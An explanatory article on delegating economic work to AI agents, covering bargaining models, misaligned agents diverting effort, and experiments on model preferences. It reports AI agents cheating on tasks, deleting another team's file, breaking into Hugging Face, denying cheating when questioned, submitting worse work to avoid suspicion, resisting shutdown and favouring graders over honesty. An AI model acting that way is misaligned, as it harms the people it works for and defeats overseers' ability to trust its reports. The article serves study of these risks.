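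This requires a very precise distortion, chosen to benefit consumers. If the seller designs the distortion instead, the price rises to about 0.82. There is little reason to expect AI shoppers' accidental errors to take the helpful form. The result therefore shows only that better-aligned shopping agents could in principle leave consumers worse off.

### Choosing a negotiator's preferences

Hadfield and Koh suggest studying delegated bargaining as a two-stage game in which the principals choose their agents' reward functions and then the agents bargain.

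Take again the machine that its seller values at $80 and a buyer at $100. Each side can send a flexible agent, which accepts any gain, or a tough one, which insists on $15 of the $20 available. Two flexible agents split the gain equally. The seller's gain comes first in each cell:

| | Buyer's agent is flexible | Buyer's agent is tough |
|---|---|---|
| **Seller's agent is flexible** | $10, $10 | $5, $15 |
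| **Seller's agent is tough** | $15, $5 | $0, $0 |

A principal does best by sending a tough agent against a flexible one and a flexible agent against a tough one, so the game has two equilibria in which the sale goes through on lopsided terms. In a third equilibrium, each side sends a tough agent half the time, a quarter of the negotiations fail, and each principal expects $7.50 rather than $10. The "race to the bottom" that worries Hadfield and Koh is therefore possible in this game but not inevitable.

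It also depends on how freely principals can shape their agents. *When Is Delegated Play Truthful?* (2026) analyses principals who can choose only what to report to a ready-made proxy. Their game is the original game with some strategies removed. If no report could make a proxy refuse an even split, neither side could send a tough agent, and the machine would always be sold.

AI agents may also have a way out that human negotiators lack, because they might be able to read each other's code. In 2004 the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz showed that programs that can do this can sustain cooperation even in a one-off prisoner's dilemma. In the example, both principals could send a program that splits the gain equally with an exact copy of itself and is tough with any other program. Neither principal could then do better by sending a different program.

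### When prices restrain a misaligned agent

Markets may or may not correct misaligned agents. In the September 2025 version of their chapter, Hadfield and Koh described a model by Jeffrey Ely and Balázs Szentes in which producers cannot perfectly distinguish good machines from ones that tend to copy themselves. The self-copying machines take over until AI produces only more AI and human consumption falls to zero.

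Pinter (2026), in *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline*, finds more scope for restraining AI agents in a model where their objectives stay fixed. Each firm's owner gives an agent some computing capacity, which the agent divides between useful work and an unauthorized task, such as passing evaluations without solving the problem. The agent values both the firm's expected profit and its own score on the unauthorized task. The owner knows this but cannot enforce a particular division. The agent diverts capacity until the gain in its score from diverting one more unit would no longer exceed the loss in expected profit.

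If the agents at all software firms divert more, engineers have less useful AI to work with, so firms want fewer engineers and wages fall until everyone is employed again. With useful AI scarcer and wages lower, one more unit of useful AI adds more to profit, which gives the agents a reason to divert less. If the unauthorized task is worth little enough to them, they may divert nothing, despite their misaligned objective. The agents hold back only because they care about profit, so an agent that valued only its score would not respond to wages.

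Shared risk weakens the restraint. Pinter assumes that diversion makes an economy-wide loss more likely, for example because one firm's failure spreads through shared systems. Such a loss destroys income but leaves the agents' scores intact. As the risk of this loss rises, useful work becomes less valuable to the agents relative to the score, so they divert more, which raises the risk further. This feedback would disappear if the loss reduced scores in the same proportion as income.

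The feedback can produce several equilibria even when the agents are identical. In Pinter's example, they divert about 3%, 35% or 87% of capacity, depending on how much they expect one another to divert, though the middle outcome is unstable. The example uses extreme numbers, with a shared loss that destroys 99% of income and has a probability of about 14% even when agents divert only 3%.

Pinter sought more plausible numbers by asking four language models, three times each, to assess a hypothetical population of software firms. Their central answers imply a single equilibrium in which agents divert between 1% and 7% of capacity. Shared risk adds at most 0.13 percentage points. However, the low diversion was mostly an input that the language models had supplied, so these figures are their estimates for hypothetical firms, not measurements.

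Private firms may still install too much AI, because each ignores its effect on wages and on the shared risk. In a one-sector example, they install 1 unit of capacity when about 0.86 would be best for people. With two sectors, they can instead install too little. For instance, more AI in making devices can make software relatively scarce and raise its price, which draws software agents back to useful work.

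Owners can also pay to check what their agents do. When every firm checks more, useful production grows and wages rise, which makes useful work less profitable and undoes part of the improvement. More checking alone therefore does not always make people better off. Under Pinter's assumptions, shifting a little spending from capacity to checking does make people better off, because agents divert less while useful output hardly changes.

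## What experiments and observed behaviour show

In formal models of delegation, the agent has a definite objective, such as a bias of 0.2 or a known preference for passing evaluations. Experiments conflict on whether real AI systems have objectives this definite.

### Do language models have preferences?

Hadfield and Koh write that current language models behave consistently with expected utility theory, the standard economic account of choice under risk. Their source is *Utility Engineering* (2025), in which Mazeika, Yin and colleagues collected 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as "You receive a pet parrot", and made 23 models choose between pairs of them. The team then looked for a utility function, which gives each outcome a number so that the model tends to choose the outcome with the higher number.

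No utility function fits a model that prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. Random choices produce such a cycle in a quarter of triples, but the largest models produced one in under 1%. Larger models also came closer to valuing a gamble at the average utility of its possible results, as expected utility theory requires. When asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, the largest models named their highest-utility option more than 60% of the time.

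GPT-4o's choices suggested some alarming values, such as valuing one Japanese life as much as about ten American lives. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, gave GPT-4o similar comparisons of countries on two answer scales. Its answers again ranked nationalities when the scale had no neutral point, but when the scale included "no preference", GPT-4o chose that answer every time, for every pair of 11 countries.

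This doesn't settle what GPT-4o prefers. A model trained to profess impartiality might take the neutral option when it's offered, even if it favours some options when forced to choose. Mazeika and colleagues had already noted that the model may deny such preferences when asked directly. But the ranking clearly depends on the form of the question, so anyone predicting an agent's behaviour has to consider which form is closer to the agent's job, since some agents, such as a shopping agent at the checkout, can't answer "no preference".

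Khan and colleagues also tested five models on opinion surveys. Reversing the order of the answers, or asking for a number instead of words, often moved a model's answers by more than the standard deviation between countries. When they prompted models to answer as people from a given country would, the gap between the models' answers and human answers was about six times the gap between different countries' answers. Better prompts reduced this to about twice the gap. This suggests that users may struggle to convey their tastes to an agent in a prompt, although the surveys covered only cultural and social opinions.

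Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, tested the utility claim more severely. They took 100 of the original outcomes and wrote seven versions of each, from worst to best. As an outcome improves, a coherent model should never become less likely to choose it over a fixed alternative. On average, models passed this test in only 59.5% of comparisons. Scores ranged from 10.1%, for a model that had only learned to predict text, to 80.1%, for Claude Opus 4.6 with reasoning switched on. Yet when models saw two versions of the same outcome side by side, they picked the better one 97% of the time.

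One small dip among the seven versions counts as a failure, but the overall trend was usually upward, so the models' preferences seem fairly reliable in outline but not in detail. Reasoning before answering raised the scores of the three GPT-5.4 models by 17 to 33 percentage points. Larger models did not reliably score higher, which conflicts with Mazeika and colleagues' finding that coherence grows with scale.

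### Choosing work and working hard

In most of these tests, the model's choice has no consequences. Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, made 20 models carry out the tasks they chose. In one experiment, models chose between a task and a version of it twice as long. Some tasks were tedious, such as converting temperatures or sorting words, and others were creative, such as inventing metaphors. With the amount of output held equal, models chose the short version more often when the task was tedious than when it was creative, and this difference was larger in more capable models.

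This weakens Hadfield and Koh's view that AI agents lack the human dislike of work. Developers presumably did not train models to dislike work on purpose, since many customers want AI for tedious jobs. Still, taking the shorter of two permitted tasks is not shirking. Wang and colleagues had no human comparison group and did not test whether a model does a dull task badly when it has no choice.

They also found that models avoid questions when the asker would not welcome the honest answer. Given a choice between such a question and an otherwise similar one, a model would pick it only about one time in seven. An employer might care more about this than about tedium if the agent decides which problems to report.

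More capable models had fewer preference cycles when choosing among questions. The same trend for occupational tasks largely disappeared once Wang and colleagues excluded models that tended to pick the option in a particular position.

A model can rank outcomes consistently without doing better work for the ones it ranks higher. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) worked out how seven models ranked outcomes, and these rankings predicted 94.4% of further choices. They then asked each model for essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations, and promised that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the work won a competition. Judges who did not know about the promises compared work done for an outcome the model ranked high with work done for one it ranked low. The work for the high-ranked outcome won 51.2% of the time, which is indistinguishable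 from chance.

The models were able to do better work. When Zhou and Ackerman urged them to make an effort, their work won 76.8% of comparisons. Promising money to a harmful cause made the work worse. So these models responded to instructions and to obvious harm, but not to their own measured preferences.

This is a problem for any mechanism that steers a trained agent by attaching consequences to its actions, because such a mechanism works only if the agent's preferences affect what it does. However, the models may not have believed the promises, and the prizes were things like lives saved in some country rather than benefits to the models themselves.

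### Pursuing something other than the intended goal

In a 2025 experiment by Betley and colleagues, a model recommended an assassin after narrow training on insecure code. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) describes the model as broadly misaligned on questions about power, harm and social views, though it could still refuse direct requests for harmful help. Later researchers produced the same effect in Qwen, Llama and Gemma models by training them on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and recommendations of extreme sports.

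Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that the misalignment caused by narrow training varies from question to question, and that a model's internal response to a question before the training helps to predict how misaligned its answer will be afterwards. In all these experiments, the researchers deliberately chose harmful data. The results therefore show that narrow training can have wide effects, which any principal who customizes an agent should know, but they do not show how often ordinary training has this result.

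Ordinary reinforcement learning has a different side effect. The grader, the automated process that scores a model in training, is a proxy for what the designer wants, and a model can learn to seek high scores instead. The two aims produce identical behaviour as long as the grader rewards the right thing. To separate them, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, changed what a model believed about its grader. They trained one copy on invented articles and memos in which the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership valued honesty. They trained a second copy on documents that swapped the two preferences. Both copies then had to choose between keeping an explicit promise to be honest and breaking it to complete a task.

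They ran this test on early and late versions of OpenAI's o3, taken from a single training run:

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewarded completion | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. On average, the models also became more likely during training to side with the grader on harmless matters of coding style, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks. Their response to conflicts between other authorities, such as users and leadership, changed comparatively little.

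These versions of o3 had no safety training, and Højmark and colleagues limit their claims to the kinds of task they tested. The result still complicates the formal theory, because in a model with caps an agent's bias is a fixed trait that the principal can try to learn. Here the same agent looked honest or dishonest depending on what it believed about scoring, so a principal who measured its bias in a test might mainly learn what the agent thought the test rewarded.

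### How often agents cheat

The security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026 to measure how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. The score is the share of runs with cheating, averaged over 25 scenarios. Faisal, in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (2026), describes a scenario in which an agent had to free up space in a file store shared by several teams. The agent deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without filing a report. Like the robot with the vase, it did its assigned job but caused harm that nobody had told it to avoid.

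GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Claude Fable 5.2 in 4.1%, Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%, Grok 4.7 in 50.9% and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. The seven best-ranked models were all from OpenAI or Anthropic. Open-weight models from Nvidia, Z.ai and Moonshot were among the worst, according to InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

The scores vary too widely to support any general statement about how far "AI agents" can be trusted. They are also averages over scenarios that Gray Swan wrote, so they are useful for comparing models but don't measure how likely an agent is to cheat on a particular firm's work.

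The UK government's AI Security Institute ran five OpenAI and Anthropic models through cybersecurity exercises with explicit rules. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that the share of runs in which a model broke the rules ranged from 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% (67 of 475) for GPT-5.4. When the institute questioned the models afterwards, they often didn't admit to cheating, and they called it wrong less than half the time, as Axios reported in *AI's alarming new skill* (2026). A principal therefore can't rely on asking an agent what it did.

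Written instructions not to cheat reduce cheating by AI models but don't eliminate it. In an experiment with 22 models, Kouremetis (*Every Model Cheats*, 2026) found that such instructions cut the cheating rate from 33.0% to 8.5%, although four models cheated more under some versions of the instructions.

Hadfield and Koh also cite safety tests in which models resisted being shut down.

### Dividing decisions between people and AI

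If an agent is good at some decisions and poor at others, a principal can hand over only part of the work. Hadfield and Koh cite a fact-checking experiment by Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025) on this point, but they changed their account of it. In September 2025 they wrote that full delegation to the AI outperformed combinations of human and AI. In December they wrote that selective delegation, in which the AI decides alone whenever it is confident enough, was close to the best possible arrangement.

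Both statements can be true. Suppose an AI checks 100 claims. It is confident about 80 of them and gets 95% of those right, but it gets only 60% of the other 20 right. A person working alone gets 75% of either group right. Full delegation to the AI yields 88 correct answers. A person who sees the AI's answers and makes the final decision could get fewer right by overruling the AI when it is correct. Giving the person only the 20 uncertain claims yields 91 correct answers, and the person doesn't have to check the other 80.

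Selective delegation works only if the AI's confidence is a good guide to its accuracy. An agent with aims of its own could overstate its confidence to keep control of the decision, which is the kind of misreporting that mechanisms have to prevent. Fact-checking also has correct answers to score everyone against, while a decision about whether to sign a ten-year lease can't be scored that way for at least ten years.

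A person and an AI can instead work on the same decision in turn. Hadfield and Koh describe a model by Zhong (2025) in which each may correct an existing mistake or introduce a new one. Whoever has the higher ratio of corrections to new mistakes should go last. Suppose a person corrects 40% of wrong decisions and spoils 10% of right ones, while an AI corrects 60% and spoils 5%. If half the decisions start out wrong, 17% are wrong at the end when the AI goes last and 21% when the person does. In 2025 Hadfield and Koh thought a human would probably still go last, but nothing in the model implies that this will continue as AI improves.

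### Buying, bargaining and the age of the evidence

A shopping agent has to turn its user's description of what they want into choices. *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (2026) tests whether a model's judgments from such a description fit any single, stable set of dollar values, and finds that they do not. An agent that relies on such judgments can make inconsistent purchases even if its user described their tastes well. The test covers only internal consistency, so a model that passed it could still be wrong about what its user wants.

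There is less evidence on bargaining. Hadfield and Koh cite two experiments. In the first, by Deng and colleagues in 2024, language models bargained roughly as the theory of alternating offers predicts. In the second, by Zhu and colleagues in 2025, there were "large disparities" in how good a deal different agents obtained. If such disparities persist, a principal with a weaker agent would lose money to one with a stronger agent, however well aligned the two agents were.

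In an experiment by Akata and colleagues (2025), models cooperated in a repeated prisoner's dilemma but failed to coordinate in the "Battle of the Sexes", a game in which both players want to agree but prefer different terms. Haggling over a price is more like the second game than the first.

Laboratory games also provide a willing partner and clear rules, which real commerce does not. The agents that started real businesses in 2026 mostly failed to find customers, so their bargaining skill hardly mattered. Findings on misconduct are more consistent between the laboratory and the outside world. Qwen 3.8 sent false invoices to real strangers. OpenAI agents that broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026 were looking for the answers to a cybersecurity test, according to InternetUA. In a British safety evaluation, agents took unauthorized actions online, as Stokel-Walker reported in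 *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests*. The last two cases began as tests, so they provide little evidence of how often agents misbehave when working for paying customers.

Experimenters can no longer assume that an agent behaves in a test as it would elsewhere. In September 2025, Hadfield and Koh wrote that AI agents would be unable to distinguish the laboratory from the real world "for the foreseeable future". Within a year, Højmark and colleagues showed that GPT-5.5 treated a conflict between the grader and the user as a test, and sided with the user for that reason. They also cite a Claude Mythos model that gained access to the correct answers but submitted a worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". A low cheating rate may therefore partly reflect an agent's skill at recognizing tests.

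Findings about competence go out of date fastest. In September 2025 Hadfield and Koh reported that the best model of 2024, GPT-4 Turbo, scored only 33% better than guessing on economic reasoning in strategic settings, and that many models barely beat guessing on profit-maximization problems. We can learn almost nothing from these results about GPT-6 Astra, which ran a simulated vending business profitably for a year.

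It is harder to predict how long findings about what models tend to do will hold. Højmark and colleagues cite signs that o3's attention to graders persists in the later models Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5. Cheating rates, by contrast, can differ sharply between models from the same company. GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest detected cheating rate of any public model that the testing organization METR had evaluated with its standard agent set-up, while GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate in a different test by Gray Swan a few months later. In Gray Swan's scenarios, an employer who replaced Gemini 3.8 Flash with Gemini 4 Neon would have cut cheating from 62.8% of runs to 8.0% with the same instructions.
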